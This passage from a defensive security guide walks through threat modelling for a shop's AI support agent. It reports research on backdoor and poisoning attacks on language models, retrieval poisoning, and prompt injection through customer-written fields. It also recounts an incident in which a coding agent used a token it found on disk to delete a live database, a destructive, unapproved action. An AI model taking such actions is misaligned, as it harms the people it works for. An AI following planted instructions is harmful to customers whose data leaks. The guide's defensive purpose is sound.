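### Turning an exclusion into a stated assumption

The shop can't inspect its supplier, but it can still state its assumptions. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes a method for doing this, developed at Intel. The method is asset-centric, meaning it starts from the things worth protecting and works towards the attacks.

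The analyst first lists the system's AI assets, which come in eight types, such as datasets, inputs, outputs and model parameters. For each asset, the analyst writes down what an attacker might be able to do to it, choosing from nine capabilities: four degrees of reading, four degrees of writing, and withholding the asset from others. One of the writing capabilities, "contribute", means adding data without being able to see the rest. A customer has this capability over the shop's prompt.

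The attacker's capabilities come from known vulnerabilities in the parts the team built, and from assumptions about what an attacker could have done to outside parts before they arrived. Assuming the worst about every outside part would leave the team unable to use any of them, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let it assume less if it can give a reason. The reason can be based on the part's provenance (the record of where it came from and who could change it), the producer's reputation, or properties of the part itself, such as wide use and study by researchers.

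The analyst then compares the combined list with the requirements of known attacks. If an attacker could meet all of an attack's requirements, the attack is in scope. If not, the analyst excludes the attack and records the unmet requirement as the reason.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a hidden trigger into a model and later uses it to control the output. The attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the model's input. Any customer can change the input by sending the shop an e-mail, so leaving backdoors out of scope depends on the assumption that no attacker contributed to the supplier's training data. The shop had never written that assumption down.

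That assumption is hard to defend. Suppliers train on huge amounts of internet text, and Rescorla cites an experiment in which 250 examples were enough to poison a model. The supplier's reputation could justify assuming that no outsider altered the finished weights on its servers, but it is little evidence of who wrote the web pages. So the backdoor goes back into scope. The shop can't clean up the training data, but a backdoored model can act only through its tools, so a cap in the refund service would limit this attack as well.

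Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the method with worked examples, which don't show that it finds more threats than other methods. Reputation is also weak evidence. The main benefit is that the shop can now argue about a specific sentence and see which threats come back into scope if it turns out to be false.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE office, ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and other outlets relayed the findings.

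The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Cathedral, an AI startup, used flaws in commercial software to reach meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic and other companies rely on this software for administration and sales. In its draft, Cathedral calls the breach a wake-up call, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations.

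Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. According to the company, Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. That account and Cathedral's 12 hours can both be right if the 12 hours began when Cathedral turned to the third-party tools. Anthropic also told the *Post* that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

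The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

How serious the intrusion looks depends on what the boundary includes. The defences held around the models, the code and customers' conversations, but outsiders got into other material the company would want to keep private through a supplier's program. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and said that connecting outside applications is a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

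An older disclosure policy, which Anthropic (2026) closed in May, excluded third parties' systems "even where under an Anthropic domain". The bug bounty rules that replaced it have no such sentence, but that doesn't settle whether Cathedral's targets were in scope in October. These policies are instructions to outsiders about what to test and report, so they don't show what Anthropic's own threat model covered. The monitoring suggests that the company was not ignoring these tools.

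A team can avoid setting its scope too narrowly by tracing where data goes and what each login can access, instead of asking who wrote the software. If the shop's newsletter program has permission to read the customer inbox, the program belongs in the threat model, even though the agent never uses it.

### Two exclusions at the shop

The shop's team now reviews the line about the supplier and another that reads "The wiki is internal". Filling in the record gives:

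| Field | Model supplier | Wiki's editing process |
|---|---|---|
| What the team leaves out | How the supplier trains, hosts and secures the model | Who edits the pages and who checks the edits |
| Why | The shop has no access to the supplier's systems | Customers cannot edit the wiki |
| Who agreed | The head of operations, at this review | Nobody |
| Who covers it instead | The supplier, under its contract, for hosting and storage; nobody for poisoned training data | The support manager, the team believed |
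| When it lapses | In 12 months, or when the model changes or the agent gains a tool | At this review |

The supplier exclusion remains but is much narrower. The analysis again covers the messages the shop sends, the answers it receives and any change of model. The yearly date is necessary because the supplier might change the model without telling anyone, and then the other condition would never take effect.

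The team can no longer justify excluding the wiki. The support manager says that she fixes spelling on pages she happens to read, and that 60 employees can edit any page. She did not know anyone was relying on her to catch malicious edits. The recorded reason for the exclusion is also too weak because it covers only customers. An employee, or a thief using an employee's password, could add hidden instructions for the agent. Someone could also mistype the 30-day limit in the returns policy as 300 days, and the agent would then promise refunds on coats bought last winter.

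Unlike the supplier, the wiki is under the shop's control, so lack of access is no excuse for leaving it out.

### Checklist for scope decisions

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| For everything the threat model calls "trusted", did the team check it? | A scope decision for whatever the team chose not to examine, and the assumptions it rests on |
| Has a named person with authority agreed to each exclusion? | An open risk, with the name of the person who has to decide |
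| Has whoever covers the excluded part confirmed that they do? | "Nobody covers this", with the threats that return |
| Does the threat model address the supplier, insiders, errors without an attacker, test environments and downstream systems? | A separate exclusion for each one missing, awaiting approval |
| Does at least one party cover every threat when the team compares the components' threat models? | The gap, as an open risk for the team that combined the components |
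| Does each exclusion have an end date and a list of changes that would end it sooner? | The missing date or changes; treat the exclusion as lapsed until someone adds them |

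## Tracing the data the system reads and learned from

Now that the wiki is back in the threat model, the shop's team has to find out where the wiki's pages come from, and do the same for everything else the model reads and for the data it learned from. The text that reaches the model is a better starting point than the team's own list of sources (e-mail, wiki, order database), which contains only what somebody remembered.

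### Working backwards from the prompt

An engineer starts at the last point before the prompt leaves for the supplier and works back from there:

1. Save the complete prompts from a few dozen varied conversations, such as a refund, a complaint with an attachment and an exchange that ran for two weeks.
2. Mark every passage with the part of the program that put it there. If nobody can mark a passage, the team has found an unlisted source.
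3. Find out where that part of the program got the passage, and continue until the trail reaches whoever wrote the text or a point where nobody knows.
4. Read the code and settings for sources that the saved prompts happened not to include.

Most passages will be user text, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memory or system instructions. In an e-mail, user text includes the customer's message, any attachments and the older messages quoted below it, which the sender can rewrite. Strangers wrote some of the tool results, even though these look like the shop's own data. For example, customers can type anything into the order database's delivery notes field.

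Stored memory means notes that an agent saves in one conversation and reads in another. The engineer has to trace each note to the conversation that produced it. Otherwise, a sentence that a stranger wrote in March can appear in June as if it were the agent's own knowledge. The shop's agent saves no notes, but it rereads its earlier replies in an e-mail thread. The engineer also has to trace the system instructions, because the program may fill in part of them from a settings page that the marketing staff can edit.

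For each source, the team records five facts:

- **Origin:** who writes the text, and how it reaches the system.
- **Writers:** everyone who can change it, according to the permission settings.
- **Review:** who checks a change before the model can read it.
- **Sensitive data:** what personal or confidential details it holds.
- **Version:** which copy the model read, so that someone can find that copy again.

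For valuable data, MAESTRO also traces where each copy is stored and when it is destroyed. This matters for retrieval because a page deleted from the wiki may remain in the search index, the separate copy that the search tool reads.

### Working backwards from the model

Training data influences the model's answers without appearing in any prompt, so the team traces it starting from the exact model version. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it web pages. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to common requests. The team lists the stages that produced its version, the datasets used in each stage and the people who wrote or collected them. It also records the same five facts.

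A company that fine-tunes a model itself has the training files and can trace them like any other source. If the shop fine-tuned a model on last year's support conversations, its customers would have written some of the training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoors, the hidden triggers described earlier, in a small add-on that adjusts a model with 7 billion parameters. Ten poisoned examples made the attack work 85% of the time on average, and fifteen made it work 96% of the time. One customer could send fifteen e-mails, but would probably also need to influence the replies. An agent open to prompt injection might write those as requested.

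The shop depends on its supplier for information about the pretraining data. It should also ask whether the supplier trains on the shop's conversations, because its customers' details would then become training data.

### Traced, partly traced, unknown

The five facts determine a source's grade:

- **Traced:** the team has an answer for all five and has checked the answers against the system.
- **Partly traced:** the team knows the origin and the writers, but another answer is missing or some answer rests only on someone's word.
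- **Unknown:** nobody can name the origin, or nobody can say who can write to the source.

The grade measures how much the team knows about a source, and the team has to decide separately how far to trust it. "None" therefore counts as an answer. Customer e-mail is traced because the team knows that anyone can write it and that nobody reviews it, even though it is the least trustworthy text in the prompt. If parts of a source have different answers, the team should grade them separately.

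"Internal" only describes where data is stored, though teams are often tempted to enter it as a grade. The delivery notes are in an internal database, but strangers write them. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on retrieval systems, considers it realistic that an attacker could edit one entry in an internal knowledge base, just as they might edit one paragraph on a public website. Teams also tend to stop investigating a source once they have labeled it "internal", as happened with the shop's wiki.

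### What an unknown source permits

Anyone who can write to a source the team doesn't know about can attempt prompt injection, just as a customer can by e-mail. But the team expects hostile e-mail and may have labelled it as untrusted in the prompt, whereas text from a help folder arrives as reference material.

An attacker can also plant a false fact without giving any instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it. This is called retrieval poisoning. *DenialRAG* describes a method in which the planted passage states the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason for preferring another. At the shop, the passage might say that the 30-day returns limit ended in March and that customers now have 300 days.

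Published success rates for such attacks can mislead. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks did much worse in realistic systems, which cut documents into chunks and so may split the planted text. Slightly rewording the user's question could also halve their success. The researchers trained a language model to write short texts that withstand both problems, without access to the system under attack. Its texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at planting false answers. If a team tries an older attack on its own wiki and it fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that a newer attack would fail too.

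A large collection offers only some protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted text was among the top ten results for 86.4% of queries in a collection of 100,000 passages, and for 74.2% in a collection of 21 million. Small collections are easier to attack. *FORGE* (2026), which attacked agents that write research reports, needed only two or three planted documents in a local collection where nothing contradicted them. The shop probably has only a handful of pages about returns, so its collection is closer to the one in *FORGE*.

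Software that looks for poisoned passages helps, but it can't replace tracing. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) had a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 13% when the system retrieved five documents per question. At 2,000 conversations a day, the shop would get about 260 false alarms daily, even counting only one per conversation.

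Data from unknown sources can also cause harm without an attacker. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish active poisoning from passive contamination, such as outdated facts or personal details that got into the data by accident. If nobody knows what a folder holds, the agent may retrieve one customer's phone number and send it to another customer. Natanzi and Tang point out that this can happen even when the model itself is safe, and that measures against a model memorising its training data do not prevent it.

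A poisoned model can leak retrieved data too. *RAGLeak* (2026) studied backdoors of this kind in three small models. The attack grew rapidly stronger as the poisoned share of the training examples rose, up to roughly 20% to 40%. An outsider would struggle to poison that much of a supplier's data, so the more likely attacker would be the supplier or someone with access to its training process.

### How few documents can poison a model

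Other backdoors need far less. The experiment with 250 examples that Rescorla cites comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

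The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

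The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This weakens the case for adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples until the model "forgets" them, which the US NSA and partners in four countries suggest in *AI Data Security* (2025). However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data alone, after the poisoning, slowly weakened a backdoor.

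Teaching a model to output gibberish is far easier than teaching it to steal data, and gibberish does less harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

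*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would reach the training data. About 3.4% of sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. At those rates, a planted comment would reach the data from about 0.13% of the pages tried, so an attacker who wants 250 planted documents in the data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate rests on simulated comments and one publicly documented set of filters, and commercial suppliers may filter differently.

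Graf and colleagues also planted text favouring one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Larger models generally kept less of the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1%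 for the smallest.

The two results may differ because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations corrects a general preference but doesn't change a rule about an unusual situation. Nobody has tested that explanation in both set-ups. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend applies to the model the shop rents.

How reliably a backdoor works depends heavily on the number of poisoned documents. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to plant 2,500 documents and nearly 400 million to plant 500,000. These figures are rough because the studies used different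 data, but they suggest that planting a reliable backdoor for agents through web comments would be hard, while a determined attacker may be able to plant a weak one.

### What documentation can settle

A supplier can document its data in several ways. Dataset documentation describes what a dataset contains and how people collected it. A bill of materials lists the parts of a software product, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) compares it to a list of ingredients. In May 2026, a G7 working group published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems, which include the identity and provenance of datasets used throughout a model's life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The G7 list is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to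 publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, providers list the main data collections and the largest websites scraped.

The shop can use these documents to find out which datasets went into its model. If someone later reports that a dataset was poisoned, the shop can check whether its model used that dataset. But neither a list of datasets nor a summary of websites can show that billions of training documents don't include 250 bad ones.

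Certificates have a similar limit. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign such a certificate even if its data contains poison that nobody has discovered.

Cryptographic hashes, short codes that change when a file changes, solve the narrower problem of detecting whether data changed after publication. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the page behind it. The NSA says this can cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original page, anyone downloading the data can discard the pages that changed. However, a page that was malicious from the start passes this check. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, published with partners abroad in March 2026,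 warns that hashes can't detect changes made before publication.

Documentation is much more useful for a small source. A team can read a few hundred wiki pages with named authors and a record of every edit.

### When the supplier will not disclose

The shop asks its supplier what the model learned from, and the supplier replies "publicly available and licensed data". That names no source, so the grade is unknown. The shop can still ask narrower questions that don't require the supplier to reveal its datasets:

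- Which exact version does the shop use, and will the supplier announce changes?
- Does the supplier train on the shop's conversations?
- How does it filter its training data, and what evidence shows that the filters work?
- Will it certify that it used no data known to be compromised, and report any it discovers later?

The answers belong in the contract where possible. NCSC-NZ recommends writing security requirements into agreements and making sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

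The shop can't make up for missing answers by testing the model. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest). Without a trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would almost certainly approve it.

Changing suppliers may help. The developers of Olmo, for example, publish the model's training data and the tools they used to select it. But Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can use the same information to get planted text past the filters, and publishing the data doesn't mean anyone has read it. Comparing answers from two suppliers' models could reveal some problems, but both models may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

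Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, which is another reason to put the refund cap outside the model. The team records the training data as unknown and links the entry to the supplier exclusion that the head of operations approved.

### Tracing the wiki and the import folder

The wiki's permission settings show that 300 contractors at an outside call centre can edit any page, as can the 60 employees. Suppose thieves have a 1 in 200 chance each year of obtaining any given account's password, independently of the others. The chance that they obtain at least one of 60 passwords in a year is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. For 360 accounts, it is about 84%. The 1 in 200 rate is invented, but at any plausible rate the risk rises steeply with the number of accounts.

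The wiki records who made each edit, except on pages copied from an older system. Nobody knows who wrote those, so the team grades them separately as unknown.

The shop also loses track of a text's source between the wiki and the prompt. The search program cuts each page into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers representing its meaning, which it uses to find passages similar to a question. It doesn't store the page's name, version or last editor. Natanzi and Tang describe this loss of provenance as a problem that still needs research, but the shop can fix much of it by storing those three details with every passage.

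While marking the saved prompts, the engineer finds a passage about courier delays that isn't on any wiki page. It came from an import folder that the search program also reads. New files, some containing customers' phone numbers, arrive there every night through a shared login. The operations staff think a courier sends the files, the courier's account manager has never heard of the feed, and the programmer who set it up has left.

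| Source | Origin | Writers | Review | Sensitive data | Version | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer e-mail | Anyone | Anyone | None | Names, addresses | Message number | Traced |
| System instructions | The shop's developers | Four developers | A second developer | None | Revision number | Traced |
| Wiki pages with an edit history | Named accounts | 60 employees, 300 contractors | None | Not checked | Lost in the search index | Partly traced |
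| Wiki pages from the older system | Not known | 60 employees, 300 contractors | None | Not checked | Lost in the search index | Unknown |
| Import folder | Not known | Not known | None | Phone numbers | None | Unknown |
| Model's training data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Model version only | Unknown |

The table leaves out the order records because the team still has to find out whether the agent's shared database account can change them. Until it does, the team can't say who their writers are, so it counts the records as unknown too.

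On the wiki, the shop can limit the search program to pages that a named employee has approved. Contractors could still suggest edits, but their changes would not reach the agent until an employee approved them. Someone would have to read and approve the pages from the older system once before the agent could use them again.

To trace the folder's files, the engineer can look up which machine uses the shared login, find the job that copies the files and ask the finance staff whether the shop pays anyone for the data. This could take days. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it, so the cautious course is to disconnect the folder from the search program in the meantime. The engineer would also have to delete the passages already in the search index, because the agent could otherwise keep retrieving them. If the feed matters to someone,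 they will probably complain, and the shop can then ask them about it.

### Checklist for data sources

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can the team name the source of every passage in a sample of real prompts? | Each unexplained passage, as an unknown source |
| Does the list of writers for each source come from the permission settings? | "Partly traced" at best, with the person who will check the settings and a date |
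| Does someone review changes before the model can read them? | "None", with the number of people who can write to the source and the threats this allows |
| Has someone checked each source for personal data? | An open risk that the agent may disclose it, with the person who will check |
| Can the team trace a retrieved passage to its page, version and last editor? | The point where the trail breaks, and the details to store there |
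| Has the supplier identified the model version and its training data? | "Unknown", with the questions the supplier declined and the limits outside the model that the shop relies on |

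## Listing tool rights and finding the critical ones

The shop's team could not grade its order records because nobody knew whether the agent's shared database account could change them. A similar question applies to every tool the agent has, because the credential behind a tool (the password, key or token that a program presents to another system) determines what the agent can do with it, not the tool's intended purpose.

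An agent's intended rights are the ones its designers had in mind, such as looking up when a parcel left the warehouse. Its effective rights are everything its credentials allow. Someone who takes over the agent through prompt injection gets the effective rights, and the agent can also do damage with any of them by mistake, without an attacker.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Because of a gap between the two, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Then it deleted the live database in nine seconds with one command to Railway, the company's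 hosting provider.

Nobody had decided to give the agent this right. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the agent found a long-lived token on disk. Crane says the token was for managing web domains but could also delete volumes, the virtual disks that hold live data. Railway (2026) calls the token "account-scoped", meaning it worked across the whole account.

Railway's handling of deletions made the damage worse. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command from a program took effect at once. The backups didn't help because they were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted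 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data, and it now applies the 48-hour delay to commands from programs too.

Crane and Railway agree about the token and the immediate deletion, though each had reason to blame the other. Crane also says that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had violated. Those rules did not limit what the token could do.

A team that checked only the credentials it had given the agent would have missed this one, so an inventory has to cover every credential the agent can reach.

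### Taking the inventory

1. **List the tools.** Take them from the settings of the running agent, because the design document may be out of date.
2. **Find the credential behind each tool.** Then search the files and settings the agent can read for any others.
3. **List everything each credential permits.** Get the list from the system that enforces the permissions, and include rights that an account inherits from a group.
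4. **Compare the list with what the agent's tasks need.**
5. **Record the difference.** Each right that no task needs becomes an entry, with the name of the person who will decide what to do about it.

The list of tools can change without anyone at the company editing it. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent look up the tools on a server and call them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that almost all programs that host agents enable new tools automatically. If a supplier's update adds a tool for deleting code repositories, the agent can use it immediately. Most of these programs also offer no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset of tools. A team can instead restrict the agent with a proxy, a program between the agent and the server that passes on only approved calls.

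Tool names are poor evidence for the third step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that no central authority verifies that MCP tools do only what their descriptions say. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner for third-party servers. It searches a server's Python code for risky operations, then runs the server in a sealed container, sends it varied inputs and monitors its behavior. This can reveal that a "calendar" tool also runs commands, but not what a remote system would allow someone to do with the tool's password, so the team still has to check the password's permissions on that system.

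For the fourth step, the team could check which rights the agent used last month. This will quickly reveal most of the unneeded rights, but it misses rare tasks, such as writing to every buyer of a recalled product. In *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (Help Net Security, 2026), Roy Katmor, head of the security company Orchid, recommends that teams compare an agent's approved purpose with its observed behaviour. Katmor sells products for this work, but the comparison is worth making even without them.

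A tool can be necessary and still be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five levels at which a team can limit rights:

- which tools the agent sees;
- whether the current step needs the tool;
- which arguments the agent may pass to it, such as an amount or a recipient;
- how much data comes back;
- how much authority the agent may hand to another agent.

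The shop's order tool, for example, returns a customer's full address and phone number even when the question is about the size of a coat.

The team completes the inventory for four of its five tools. For the fifth, database queries, it has to wait until the database administrator lists the shared account's permissions.

| Tool | Credential | What the tasks need | What the credential permits | Difference |
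|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the help pages | Search program's key | Read approved pages | Read every passage in the index | Pages nobody has approved |
| Read orders | Order service key | Read the orders of the customer who wrote | Read anyone's orders | All other customers' orders |
| Issue refunds | Refund service key | Refund orders that customers returned | Refund any order, as often as the agent asks | Orders nobody returned, and unlimited repeats |
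| Send e-mail | Login to the shop's mailbox | Reply to the customer | Write to any address, delete messages, set up forwarding | New addresses, deletion and forwarding |

The refund row leaves out the amount because the team hasn't yet tested the $500 cap. Nobody had expected the forwarding right. Someone who controlled the agent for a minute could use it to have copies of all future customer mail sent to an outside address, and the copies would keep arriving after the shop switched the agent off.

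### How common excess rights are

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed which sensitive functions 2,562 MCP plugins call, and found that 1,438 (56%) used the network, 1,237 (48%) used system resources and 613 (24%) used files. Powerful tools are therefore common, but these figures don't measure how much of their access is excessive, since some tools need it to work, as a weather tool needs the network.

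To measure a tool's excess rights, researchers have to compare what it does with what it is for. *SkillScope* (2026) did this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. It confirmed over-privileged actions in 2,211 skills in the category "tools" and 1,608 in "productivity-tools". By its percentages, these are about a third and a quarter of the over-privileged skills, which implies roughly 6,600 in total. The breakdown shows which categories have the most over-privileged skills, but not how likely a given skill is to be over-privileged. Most of the excess came from the skills' written instructions, so a team that scans only their code would miss much of it.

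Credentials are often broad because the issuing system offers nothing narrower, or because a broad one is easiest to get. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub, the site where programmers store code. One common type of token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and covers every repository the user can reach, even if the user wants help with only one. The same paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more rights than they needed, and a security vendor's finding that accounts in several companies' clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, so the habit of granting too many rights extends beyond them.

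Unlike older programs, agents choose among their tools, and they often choose a stronger one than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a weaker tool was sufficient. Most sometimes picked the stronger tool anyway, at rates that varied by model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests that this happens because agents usually plan without any signal of how much privilege each tool carries.

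The agents in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* also switched to stronger tools much more often after a tool had failed. At the shop, this could happen whenever the order service is slow. The agent might look up an order, get an error, and try a database query instead.

One easy remedy is to label each tool with its level of privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labels alone often only delayed an agent's switch to a more powerful tool. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work was consistently more effective. The paper still treats labels as a supplement to limits enforced outside the model.

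Flaws in an agent's code can extend its rights further. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular open-source coding agents. The audit software traced an average of 14 possible attack paths per agent from the code, then tried to trigger each one in the running agent. About 63% of the paths worked, confirming 44 vulnerabilities. In one type, an agent can be steered into reading files outside the folder it should be limited to. Which files it can reach depends on the operating-system account it runs under, so that account belongs in the inventory too.

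### Six tests for a critical right

To find the critical rights, whose misuse would do serious or irreversible harm, the team asks six questions about each right:

- **Does it move money?** This includes vouchers, credit notes and orders to suppliers.
- **Does it send data outside the company?** A web request can carry data as well as an e-mail can.
- **Does it run code?** Code can do whatever the account running it can do, so this one right may contain many others.
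- **Does it change permissions?** An attacker could use it to obtain any right still missing.
- **Does it read secrets?** Each password or key the agent reads adds another credential to the inventory.
- **Is the effect impossible to undo?** The team should answer this by restoring something, because PocketOS had backups too.

If any answer is yes, the team treats the right as critical until someone with authority decides otherwise. The questions are deliberately broad. They would flag even a tool that sends only the fixed message "We have received your e-mail", but a person can dismiss that flag in a few seconds.

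The questions apply to each right rather than each tool, since one tool can include both harmless and critical rights. How the agent exercises a right can also matter. At Railway, deleting a volume could be undone when it was done on the website, but not when a program did it.

At the shop, issuing refunds is critical because it moves money. Sending e-mail is critical because it sends data outside and can't be undone. Searching the help pages and reading orders pass all six tests.

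### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file, where it records how much each person used it. A user who can't open that file tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The computer lets the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler has permission to write to that file.

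Each permission in this story is reasonable. The trouble is that the computer checked the compiler's rights when it should have checked the user's.

The shop's agent is a deputy of this kind. A customer can't query the order database but can write to an agent that can. The database checks the shared account and can't detect that a stranger's e-mail prompted the query. Natanzi and Tang list a "cross-tool" confused deputy among the typical weaknesses of agents. At the shop, a customer might type an instruction into an order's delivery notes. The order tool would return the notes to the agent, which would follow the instruction and misuse the e-mail tool.

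The usual fix is to check the rights of the person the agent is acting for. The shop's order tool could refuse any order that doesn't belong to the customer in the current conversation. The ordinary program around the model would have to supply the customer's identity, because an attacker who controls the model could make it name any customer. Senders can also forge e-mail addresses, so the customer would have to log in before the agent discussed an order. Having to log in will annoy some customers who only want to know where their parcel is.

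### Harmless rights that are dangerous together

Reading orders passed all six tests, but it becomes dangerous when the agent can also read incoming e-mail and send replies. An attacker could e-mail the shop with a hidden instruction to look up another customer's orders. The agent would read the e-mail, fetch the orders and include them in its reply.

The attack needs private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages, a combination that security writers often call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the attack, but the shop can't remove any of them completely because a support agent has to read e-mail, look up orders and answer. The shop can reduce the risk by restricting the order tool to the sender's own orders, provided it knows who the sender is. Restricting the e-mail tool to replies doesn't help, because the attacker is the person who gets the reply.

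Rights to change data create other combinations, such as raising an order's price before refunding the order. If the agent could write delivery notes, an attacker could use one conversation to leave instructions in them for the next.

Checking combinations one at a time soon becomes impractical. Five tools form 10 pairs and 10 triples, but 40 tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that whoever manipulates an agent gains the capabilities of all its tools together. So the team can instead list every right and ask what a hostile person who had them all would do. *MCP-38* also warns that such lists grow, because new features bring new permissions and nobody withdraws the old ones.

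### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Rights can also combine across several people's computers. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the company's account of how they did it.

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets (the accounts that hold its currency) downloaded a malicious version of a developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September, they invited a second engineer to job interviews at a fake company and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they took over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the wallets.

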